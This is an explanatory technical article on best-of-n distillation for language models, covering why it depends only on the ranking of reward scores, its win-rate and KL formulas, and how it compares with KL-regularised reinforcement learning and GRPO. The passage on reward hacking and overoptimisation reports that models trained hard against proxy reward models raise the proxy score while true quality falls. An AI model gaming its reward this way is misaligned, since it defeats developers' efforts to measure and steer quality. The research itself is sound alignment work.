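# Does best-of-n distillation depend on the scale or shape of the reward?

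## What is best-of-n distillation, and what would it mean for it to ignore the reward's scale?

Best-of-n distillation is a method for training language models. Best-of-n sampling has a model write n answers to the same prompt, scores each with a second model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Distillation trains the first model to produce that kind of answer in a single attempt. Developers use it late in training, when the model already writes fluently, to bring its answers closer to what people want.

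Best-of-n distillation uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 4 points counts the same as a lead of 0.1. Most training at this stage gives the larger lead more weight. Some of the method's designers suspect that using only the order also makes it harder for a model to exploit mistakes in the scoring, which is a much bigger claim.

### Where the scores come from

The *reference model* is the language model before this stage. It has usually been trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. It gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability, so sampling twice normally produces two different answers.

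The *reward model* gives each answer to a prompt a number meant to express its quality. Developers usually build it from comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two texts than to grade one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labellers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They released 64,832 such comparisons. They then took a language model, added a component that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary the higher number. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952:

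$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_0$ are two answers, and $r$ is the reward. People should prefer $y_1$ about 73% of the time if its reward is 1 point higher than that of $y_0$, and about 98% of the time if it is 4 points higher.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If 5 were added to every score for a prompt, the model would fit the comparisons equally well. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns more generally that raw reward-model outputs can have an arbitrary scale and offset.

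The scale is less arbitrary than the offset, though. Doubling every score would predict more lopsided judgements than the labellers gave, so the comparisons provide some information about how far apart two answers' scores should be. But this holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) point out in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that it is not obvious when they do. In their view, preference judgements alone identify the reward only up to a *monotone transformation*, a change of the scores that preserves their order.

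### Selecting answers, or training the model

Given a reference model and a reward model, best-of-n needs no further training, but it takes extra compute every time someone uses the system. A service that runs best-of-16 generates sixteen answers and shows one. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) note in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that running the samples in parallel does not help with this, since the hardware still produces only one usable answer for every n. The returns also diminish as n grows, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) observes, while each extra answer takes the same amount of compute.

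The standard alternative is to use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to give high-scoring answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, popularized doing this in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Training takes a lot of compute up front (Stiennon and colleagues needed roughly 320 GPU-days for their 6.7-billion-parameter model), but afterwards each answer takes only one sample.

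A model that chases reward alone can drift a long way from where it started. Developers therefore measure the drift, usually with the *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. It is zero when the two give every answer the same probability. If the reference model splits evenly between two answers and the trained model splits 90 to 10, it comes to about 0.37.

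*KL-regularised reinforcement learning* trains for high reward minus a charge for this drift:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues used this penalty to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training. The best possible solution, called the *exponential tilt*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

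Best-of-n distillation also moves computation from inference to training, but it trains the model to reproduce the distribution of best-of-n winners instead of the exponential tilt. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat it as one of several ways to move computation into training, alongside reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on answers that pass a check.

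### Four grades of ignoring the scale

"The scale does not matter" can mean several things. A method has an *invariance* when a given transformation of the scores leaves its target, or the resulting model, unchanged. This section considers four kinds of transformation, each of which allows more changes to the scores than the one before.

The mildest change is adding a constant. For example, one reward model scores answers from 0 to 1, and another gives the same scores minus a half. The next mildest change also multiplies the scores by a positive constant. Subtracting a half and then multiplying by 40 gives scores from -20 to 20 and makes every gap between answers 40 times as large.

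A strictly increasing map can also stretch some gaps between rewards and shrink others. In one experiment, Amini and colleagues used a classifier's estimate of the probability that a film review is positive as the reward, which runs from 0 to 1. The classifier could instead report log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, which might run from about -20 to 20 for a confident classifier. Both scales rank all reviews identically, but a gap that is large on one can be small on the other.

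Suppose that the reference model is equally likely to write reviews A, B and C, and that $\beta$ is 1:

| Form of the score | A | B | C | Odds of C against B after the exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.09 to 1 |
| Probability minus 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 1.09 to 1 |
| The same, times 40 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 19.6 | 37 to 1 |
| Log-odds | 0.00 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 11 to 1 |

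Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the exponential tilt, because the rescaling at the end cancels it. Multiplying the reward by 40 changes the result a great deal, although a developer could undo this by multiplying $\beta$ by 40 too. No choice of $\beta$ restores the original result in the last row, because switching between probabilities and log-odds changes the relative sizes of the gaps. B's lead over A is more than four times C's lead over B in probabilities, but smaller than C's lead over B in log-odds. Best-of-n keeps C in every row whenever C is among the candidates.

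The most permissive grade allows a different increasing map for each prompt. Suppose one teacher marks history essays out of 20 and another marks chemistry papers out of 100. Their marks can't be compared with each other, but the best paper in each pile is still the best. A reward model might score poems between 0 and 1 and solutions to arithmetic problems between -20 and 20. With a single $\beta$ for all prompts, KL-regularised reinforcement learning would then change the arithmetic answers a lot and the poems very little. Some algorithms partly correct for this. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Dai and Du describe, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. This removes any shift or uniform stretch specific to a prompt, but it doesn't undo a nonlinear change, such as converting probabilities to log-odds.

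Best-of-n selection has all four invariances because it compares only answers to the same prompt and uses only their order. The map does have to be *strictly* increasing. Rounding the scores to whole stars, for example, may create ties for first place, and then the winner depends on how the software breaks them. A training algorithm with an invariant target can still depend on the reward's scale, for instance if one of its steps uses the raw scores.

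### When the score and the quality part ways

So far the scores have passed for quality itself. They are really a stand-in. The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises, and the *true reward* is the quality that the score should track. In the simplest picture they differ by an error:

$$r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \varepsilon(x,y)$$

Training can raise the average proxy reward by finding better answers or by finding answers whose proxy reward has a large positive error. *Reward hacking* is the second case, in which the proxy reward rises because of its errors while the true reward stalls or falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines a closely related term, *overoptimization*, as the stage at which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward.

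In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models against an early version of their reward model, optimising some lightly and others heavily, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

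Studying overoptimisation with human labellers is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a fixed "gold" reward model. This model supplied the labels for training the proxies and served as the true reward. Both reinforcement learning and best-of-n overoptimised the proxies. Best-of-n did so at a smaller KL divergence, but the relationship between proxy and gold scores looked similar for the two methods.

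### From a summarisation trick to a training method

Papers on later distillation methods trace best-of-n for language models to the same 2020 summarisation work. Stiennon and colleagues used it partly to compare metrics. They picked the best of increasingly many candidate summaries according to each metric and measured how human approval changed. When they selected by ROUGE, an older metric that counts overlapping words, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they selected by a reward model. By 2023 other groups were fine-tuning models directly on best-of-n winners, as if people had written them.

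Three papers in the middle of 2024 then made the winners' distribution an explicit target. In June, Gui and colleagues at the University of Chicago published BoNBoN, which trains on both the best and the worst of n answers. In July, Amini and colleagues at ETH Zürich published variational best-of-n, which minimises a KL divergence to the best-of-n distribution. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind published *BOND* the same month and used it to fine-tune several openly released models, including Gemma 1.1 and RecurrentGemma. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Faster WIND*, argued that the iterative form of BOND takes too much computation to be practical and proposed a related method that needs less.

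The Chicago paper argues that if comparisons fix the reward only up to a monotone transformation, average reward is a poor measure of success, because it changes with the transformation. The paper instead uses the *win rate*, which is how often an answer from the trained model beats an independent answer from the reference model.

The other two papers state the invariance explicitly. Amini and colleagues write that their objective stays the same under any strictly increasing function of the rewards, and suggest that it "may be less sensitive to outliers and the scale of rewards". They think this is important because reinforcement learning is notoriously sensitive to scale. Sessa and colleagues also note the invariance. They conjecture that their target is more robust to reward hacking than standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, both because of this invariance and because of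 the shape of the reward that best-of-n implicitly maximises. That reward is roughly the logarithm of an answer's rank among the reference model's answers. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd is therefore worth as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th, so the target puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than on finding brilliant ones. The conjecture is worded the same way in the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

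Ignoring the reward's scale has some appeal because it limits the effect of extreme scores. If a reward model gives one strange answer a score of 1,000 when all the others score between -20 and 20, a method that uses only the order will treat that answer the same as if it had scored 21. But the same paper warns that too large an n will eventually cause overoptimisation.

The conjecture raises two questions that may have different answers. The first is whether training still leads to the same model if someone shifts, stretches or bends the scores without changing their order. The second is whether errors in the reward matter. The 2020 reward model, for example, was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller's edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. If the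 reward model scores a longer, worse summary above a shorter, better one, that order stays the same under every strictly increasing map, whether the scores run from 0 to 1 or from -20 to 20.

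## Why does best-of-n selection depend only on the ranking?

Best-of-n uses the scores only to find the highest of n candidates, so only their order should matter. The formula for how often each answer is selected confirms this and makes the conditions explicit. It also describes the target of distillation.

### How often each answer wins

The main ingredient is the *quantile reward*, written $F$. For an answer $y$, it is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than $y$:

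$$F(y) = P_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y') \le r(x,y)\big]$$

An answer with $F = 0.9$ scores at least as high as 90% of what the reference model writes for that prompt.

The easiest case is an idealised one, in which the reference model has so many possible answers that it never writes the same one twice, and no two answers have the same score. Mathematicians call this the continuous case. Suppose that the first candidate is $y$. It wins if the other $n-1$ candidates all score lower. Each of them does so with probability $F(y)$, so all of them do with probability $F(y)^{n-1}$. Any of the n candidates could have been the winner, which adds a factor of n:

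$$\pi_n(y) = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

With n = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely as under the reference model. An answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely, and one at the 10th percentile becomes 1/250 as likely.

Real models do repeat themselves, especially when the answer is short. If two of the candidates are copies of $y$, the formula above counts that draw twice. Sessa and colleagues avoid the double counting by asking where $y$ first appears. If it first appears in position $i$, the $i-1$ candidates before it must score strictly lower, and the $n-i$ candidates after it must score no higher. Write $F_<(y)$ for the share of reference answers that score strictly lower than $y$. Adding up the positions gives Theorem 1 of the BOND paper:

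$$\pi_n(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_<(y)^{i-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,F(y)^{n-i} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,F(y)^{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{F_<(y)}{F(y)}\right]^{i-1}$$

The last sum corrects for repeats and always lies between 1 and n. For the worst possible answer it equals 1, because that answer wins only when all n candidates are copies of it. For a rare answer with many worse ones, $F_<$ and $F$ are nearly equal, so the sum is close to n and the result is close to the continuous formula.

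Amini and colleagues count the same wins differently, by the number $k$ of candidates that are copies of $y$:

$$\pi_n(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^k\,F_<(y)^{n-k}$$

Both sums simplify to the same short expression:

$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - F_<(y)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no candidate beats $y$, and the second is the probability that every candidate loses to it. If no candidate beats $y$ and they don't all lose to it, at least one of them must be $y$, and $y$ wins. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the distribution in this form in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, and point out that it still makes sense when n is not a whole number. A distillation method can therefore aim for the distribution for n = 2.5, even though it is impossible to draw 2.5 candidates.

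### Changing the scores without changing the result

The reward appears in these formulas only inside $F$ and $F_<$, and both of those only ask whether one score is higher than another. Let $m$ be any strictly increasing function. Then

$$m\big(r(x,y')\big) \le m\big(r(x,y)\big) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r(x,y') \le r(x,y)$$

so replacing $r$ with $m(r)$ leaves $F$, $F_<$ and the distribution of winners as they were. *InfAlign* (2024), which calls the quantile the "calibrated" reward, proves the same invariance as a lemma. Since $F$ compares only answers to the same prompt, the argument also works if $m$ differs from prompt to prompt.

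A small example makes the contrast with the exponential tilt visible. Suppose that the reference model has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that their rewards are 1, 2 and 3. The quantiles are then 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With n = 2, A wins with probability 0.5² = 0.25, B with 0.8² − 0.5² = 0.39, and C with 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Now raise C's reward from 3 to 10:

| | A | B | C |
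|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best-of-2, rewards 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Best-of-2, rewards 1, 2, 10 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Exponential tilt, $\beta$ = 1, rewards 1, 2, 3 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Exponential tilt, $\beta$ = 1, rewards 1, 2, 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.9992 |

Best-of-2 returns C 36% of the time because that is how often two draws contain at least one C. Giving C a larger reward cannot raise that figure. The only way to get C more often is to draw more candidates. Four draws contain it 59% of the time, and 16 draws 97% of the time. The number n therefore plays the same role as $\beta$ in KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

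Other ways of selecting among samples do depend on the size of the reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes drawing n candidates and picking one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, this is ordinary best-of-n. When $\lambda$ stays fixed and n grows, the result approaches the exponential tilt. In the three-answer example with n = 2 and $\lambda$ = 1, raising C's reward from 3 to 10 raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.36. However large the reward, this probability can't exceed the chance that C appears in at least one of the two draws.

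Beirami and colleagues analyse another related method, "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps sampling until an answer's score reaches a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 2.5, the method always returns C. If someone halves all the rewards but not the threshold, no answer reaches it and the sampling never stops.

### Two numbers that hold for every reward

In the continuous case, the quantile of a random reference answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as *InfAlign* also proves. Best-of-n is then equivalent to drawing n random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the largest. This holds for every prompt and every reward model, so some properties of best-of-n are constants.

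One of them is the win rate. An answer at quantile $u$ beats a fresh answer from the reference model with probability $u$, and the density of winners at $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging gives

$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

If we draw n + 1 answers from the reference model, apply best-of-n to the first n and keep the last for comparison, each answer is equally likely to be the best of the set. The best-of-n answer therefore beats the last one n times out of n + 1.

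The KL divergence from the reference model follows in the same way. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of answers at quantile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winners:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The second term arises because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over the winners, and the factor contains it $n-1$ times.

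| n | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.62 |

Gui and colleagues state both results as a theorem. Neither formula contains the reward, so if a reward model gave every text a random but fixed number, best-of-16 would still have a win rate of 94%, as long as the same numbers decided the comparisons. A high win rate is therefore no evidence of quality when the same reward model selects and judges the answers. In their summarisation experiment, Amini and colleagues trained against a reward model with 2.8 billion parameters and used a larger one, with 6.9 billion, only for evaluation.

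Real models give separate answers definite probabilities, so for them the two constants are upper bounds. Many papers, including Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summaries, had treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that has two answers, each with probability one half. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer, and the true divergence levels off at log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 1.84 at n = 16 and rises without limit. The win rate levels off at 0.75, because the reference model writes the better answer half the time and Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win.

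The error always goes in this direction because the continuous formula weights parts of the same answer differently. Each answer occupies a stretch of the quantiles from 0 to 1, as long as its probability. The formula gives more weight to the upper end of each stretch than to the lower end, but best-of-n can only select an answer as a whole. The true distribution therefore spreads the weight evenly within each stretch, which brings it closer to the reference model and lowers the divergence. In the example with A, B and C, best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.14 and a win rate of 0.64, while the formula gives 0.19 and 0.67.

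The size of the error depends on the prompt. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ and the win rate by at most $(n-1)\delta/2$. For n = 16 and answers no likelier than one in a million, the first bound is below 0.0005. Gui and colleagues are right that such an error is negligible, and most answers of a paragraph or more are much less likely than that. But for short factual answers, the error can be noticeable. Beirami and colleagues tested a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found the KL formula clearly too high even at n of about 20. Published plots that use the formula overstate how far best-of-n drifts from the reference model, so they make the method look slightly worse than it is.

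### Ties, clipping and rounding

The proof so far assumes that no two answers have the same score. When several do, $F^n - F_<^n$ is the probability that the winner comes from the tied group, and a separate rule has to pick the winner from that group. Sessa and colleagues allow any fixed order among tied answers, and Amini and colleagues suggest alphabetical order as one option. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) assumes a uniformly random choice.

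The choice makes a difference. Give B and C the same reward of 2, leave A at 1, and draw two candidates. A still wins 25% of the time, and B and C share the other 75%:

| Rule for ties between B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C always wins | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| B always wins | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Random choice between the tied candidates | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Software that keeps the first of the highest-scoring candidates produces the last row, since the candidates arrive in random order. Under any of these tie-breaking rules, a strictly increasing map of the reward doesn't change the result, because it preserves existing ties and creates no new ones, and the rules don't use the scores.

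A map that is increasing but not strictly increasing can change the selection, because it can give different rewards the same value. *Clipping*, for example, replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling. In the original example, a ceiling of 2 turns the rewards 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 2, and the random rule then lowers C's share from 0.36 to 0.30. Rounding can also create ties, and a reward that records only pass or fail is the extreme case.

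Clipping does more damage as n grows. Suppose the ceiling affects only the top 5% of the reference model's answers. Two or more candidates reach it in 1.4% of draws with n = 4, 19% with n = 16, and 96% with n = 100. A ceiling that seems harmless when a developer tests it with a few samples can therefore produce ties for first place in almost every draw when n is large, leaving the tie rule to pick the winner.

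Rounding can also create ties. The conversion from log-odds to probability is strictly increasing, but in single precision, a common number format, log-odds of 18 and 25 both become a probability of exactly 1. A classifier that reports probabilities may therefore give tied scores to its most confident cases, even when their log-odds differ.

### Adding scores together

Developers often want several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) describes a weighted average of the separate rewards as a common way to combine them. An order-preserving transformation of the combined reward doesn't change which answer best-of-n selects, but transforming one of the separate rewards before averaging can.

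*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes just such a transformation. It first centres each reward by subtracting a baseline and then takes the logarithm of the sigmoid $\sigma$, the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. This map is strictly increasing, so with a single reward it would leave best-of-n unchanged. Here is what it can do to two answers when there are two rewards, already centred:

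| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, original rewards | 6.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Answer 2, original rewards | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Answer 1, after log-sigmoid | −0.00 | −2.13 | −2.13 |
| Answer 2, after log-sigmoid | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

Answer 1 is still more helpful and answer 2 is still more harmless, but answer 2 now wins. The log-sigmoid flattens at high scores, so answer 1 gains only 0.2 from being more helpful and loses 1.9 from being less harmless.

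The transformation is meant to favor answers that are good in both respects. If $\sigma(r)$ is the probability that an answer is good in one respect, then adding the logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects the chance that the answer is good in both, which is 12% for answer 1 and 67% for answer 2. With the original rewards, a high score in one respect can offset a very low score in another, which the 2025 paper on utility-inspired transformations treats as a safety problem.

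Changing the units of one model's scores can be enough to reorder the answers. If the harmlessness scores were twice as large, the original sums would become 2 and 4.5, and answer 2 would win without any nonlinear change to the scores. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores still preserves the ranking if no nonlinear change follows, because it raises every total equally.

A length penalty works like a second reward. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.01 points per word to discourage padding. A 300-word answer with a reward of 5 then scores 2, and a 100-word answer with a reward of 3.5 scores 2.5, so best-of-n selects the short one. If the developer switches to a reward model whose scores are ten times as large and keeps the same penalty, the totals become 47 and 34, and best-of-n selects the long one.

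## Which reward shape does best-of-n put in place of the original one?

Best-of-n does not depend on how far apart the scores are, but it still makes some answers much more likely than others. In effect, it replaces the gaps in the original reward with gaps that depend only on rank and have a simple formula.

### Best-of-n as reinforcement learning

The exponential tilt reweights the reference model's answers by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and best-of-n, in the continuous case, reweights them by $nF^{n-1}$. Because $F^{n-1}$ equals $\exp((n-1)\log F)$, the two have the same form:

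$$\pi_n(y) = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log F(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{n-1}$$

Best-of-n is therefore exactly the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning when the reward is $\log F$ and $\beta$ is $1/(n-1)$. The n in front makes the probabilities sum to 1. Sessa and colleagues derive this result and add a correction to the reward for models that can produce the same response more than once. The correction lies between 0 and $\log n/(n-1)$, which is 0.30 for n = 8, and they found it made little difference in training.

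Drawing more candidates weakens the KL penalty. $\beta$ is 1 for n = 2, 1/7 for n = 8 and about 0.01 for n = 100. For n = 8, answers at different quantiles fare as follows:

| Quantile of the answer | Reward, log F | Probability relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.00000000000008 |
| 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | −0.29 | 1.07 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 3.83 |
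| 0.99 | −0.01 | 7.46 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 8 |

The logarithm is *concave*, meaning it flattens as it rises. An answer gains 0.69 points by moving from the 10th percentile to the 20th, but only 0.11 by moving from the 90th to the top. The penalty grows without limit as the percentile approaches zero, but the reward for a high percentile is capped. Best-of-8 makes even an outstanding answer at most eight times as likely, so if the reference model writes it once in a million attempts, best-of-8 returns it about eight times in a million.

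This shape puts more weight on avoiding bad answers than other reward shapes do, but best-of-8 still strongly favours the top answers. Exponentiating the reward in the tilt undoes the logarithm and gives the factor $8F^7$, which gets steeper as $F$ rises. The winner comes from the top tenth of the reference model's answers in 57% of draws and from the bottom half in only 0.4%.

### What ordinary training already ignores

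KL-regularised training with the original reward is also unaffected by some changes to the scores. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify reward transformations by what they leave unchanged. They study agents that take many actions in a row. A language model scored once on a complete answer is the simplest case, with a single action.

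One of Skalse and colleagues' classes, *potential shaping*, then amounts to adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, and the constant can differ between prompts. They prove that potential shaping does not change policies that choose actions with probabilities proportional to an exponential of their value. The exponential tilt is one such policy.

Their next class, *positive linear scaling*, multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Retuning $\beta$ makes up for this, unless the multiplier differs between prompts. A third class, *monotonic transformations*, also allows bends. (Skalse and colleagues require these to map zero to zero, which makes no difference here because constants cancel.)

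GRPO removes constants and multipliers separately for each prompt, because it standardises the rewards within each group of answers. As *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, the number that drives the update for answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero and matters only when the rewards are almost equal.

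Bends survive the standardisation. Take the three film reviews with scores of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, and suppose that they form a group:

| Form of the score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, standardised | −1.39 | +0.49 | +0.91 |
| Log-odds, standardised | −1.21 | −0.04 | +1.24 |

With probabilities, GRPO makes review B more likely. With log-odds, it makes B slightly less likely, although B ranks second either way.

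There are two exceptions. If the reward is only pass or fail, its shape cannot change, because any strictly increasing map of two values only shifts and stretches them. And if the group contains only two answers, standardising gives +1 to the better one and −1 to the worse one, whatever the gap between them, so the objective depends only on which answer has the higher reward, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) notes. In larger groups, the size of the gaps also affects the objective.

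| Method | Constant for each prompt | One multiplier for all prompts | A multiplier for each prompt | Any strictly increasing map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, fixed β | ignored | matters | matters | matters |
| Exponential tilt, β retuned | ignored | ignored | matters | matters |
| GRPO, groups of three or more | ignored | ignored | ignored | matters |
| GRPO, groups of two | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |
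| Best-of-n | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored |

The GRPO rows leave out $\epsilon$. For a developer who already uses GRPO or tunes $\beta$ carefully, best-of-n therefore mainly adds invariance to nonlinear changes in the reward that preserve its ranking of responses.

### What comparisons reveal about the reward

Whether it is good that best-of-n ignores the reward's shape depends on whether that shape means anything. Gui and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because in their setup people always prefer the answer with the higher reward, so their comparisons reveal only how the answers rank.

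Average reward is then not a well-defined goal. Suppose one model always writes review B, and another writes A half the time and C half the time. The first model has the higher average in probabilities (0.90 against 0.745), but the second has the higher average in log-odds (2.30 against 2.20). We can't tell from the comparisons which average to use. The win rate is the same on either scale. If the reference model writes the three reviews equally often and a tie counts as half a win, both models have a win rate of 50%.

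Skalse and colleagues offer a general test of whether ambiguity in the reward matters for a given use. It does not matter if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. With error-free comparisons, this condition holds for best-of-n but not for the exponential tilt.

But the errors in real comparisons are informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of people who prefer the better answer shows how much higher its reward is. If nobody made mistakes, that share would be 100% whether the difference was small or large. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of noise determine the reward more precisely than error-free ones do.

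If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and there are enough comparisons, the data determine rewards up to a constant for each prompt. That constant cancels when two models answer the same prompts, so average reward is a meaningful way to compare them, and the identifiability argument fails. Defending the argument requires doubting the Bradley–Terry curve, as Gui and colleagues do.

There is good reason for doubt, at least about large gaps. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. A common alternative uses the cumulative normal curve in place of $\sigma$. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C equally often, Bradley–Terry predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 89%. It would take thousands of judgements to tell the two apart.

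For larger gaps, no one collects enough judgements of a single pair to tell the two curves apart. If A is preferred to B and B to C, each 98.2% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 3,000 judgements, and the normal curve predicts about once in 70,000. When a reward model scores two answers 8 points apart, that gap comes mostly from the assumed curve.

Comparisons therefore reveal more than the order. They contain usable information about the size of small reward gaps, but very little about large ones. Best-of-n ignores gap sizes, while the exponential tilt treats them all as accurate and reacts most strongly to the large gaps, about which the data are least informative.

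### The best reward for winning

Suppose that a developer accepts the win rate as the goal. The win rate is the average of $F$ over the trained model's answers, so maximising it under a KL penalty is ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning with $F$ as the reward. Gui and colleagues show that the optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(c\,F(y)\big)$$

where a larger $c$ allows more drift. In the continuous case, its win rate is $w = 1 - \frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{e^c-1}$ and its KL divergence is $cw - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}$. Choosing $c$ so that the divergence matches that of best-of-n gives a direct comparison:

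| n | KL divergence | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 4.92 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 9.05 |

The gap is largest at n = 2, where Gui and colleagues also report it as just under one percentage point. They call best-of-n "essentially optimal" because the gap is so small.

The two targets are less alike at the bottom of the ranking. With $F$ as the reward, moving up by ten percentiles is worth the same everywhere. At the KL divergence of best-of-8, the optimal tilt returns an answer from the reference model's worst tenth about once in 5,800 attempts, while best-of-8 does so once in 100 million. Both rates are too small to affect the win rate much, but they could matter a great deal if the worst tenth contains dangerous advice. In exchange, the optimal tilt makes the very best answers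 nine times as likely as they are under the reference model, compared with eight times for best-of-8.

The identifiability argument doesn't favour either $F$ or $\log F$, because $F$, and therefore any function of it, stays the same under every strictly increasing map of the scores. The developer has to choose between them based on what they want the model to do. If the developer cares about the average reward itself, as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) think developers should in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, neither shape is right in general.

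### Choosing the shape on purpose

Some researchers treat the shape as a design decision. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, whose log-sigmoid can change the ranking when a developer adds several rewards together, also recommends it for a single reward. The paper counts an answer as "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen comparison answer, and it aims to make the model sample from the good answers. It shows that the reward for this is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good:

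$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{comparison}}(x)\big)$$

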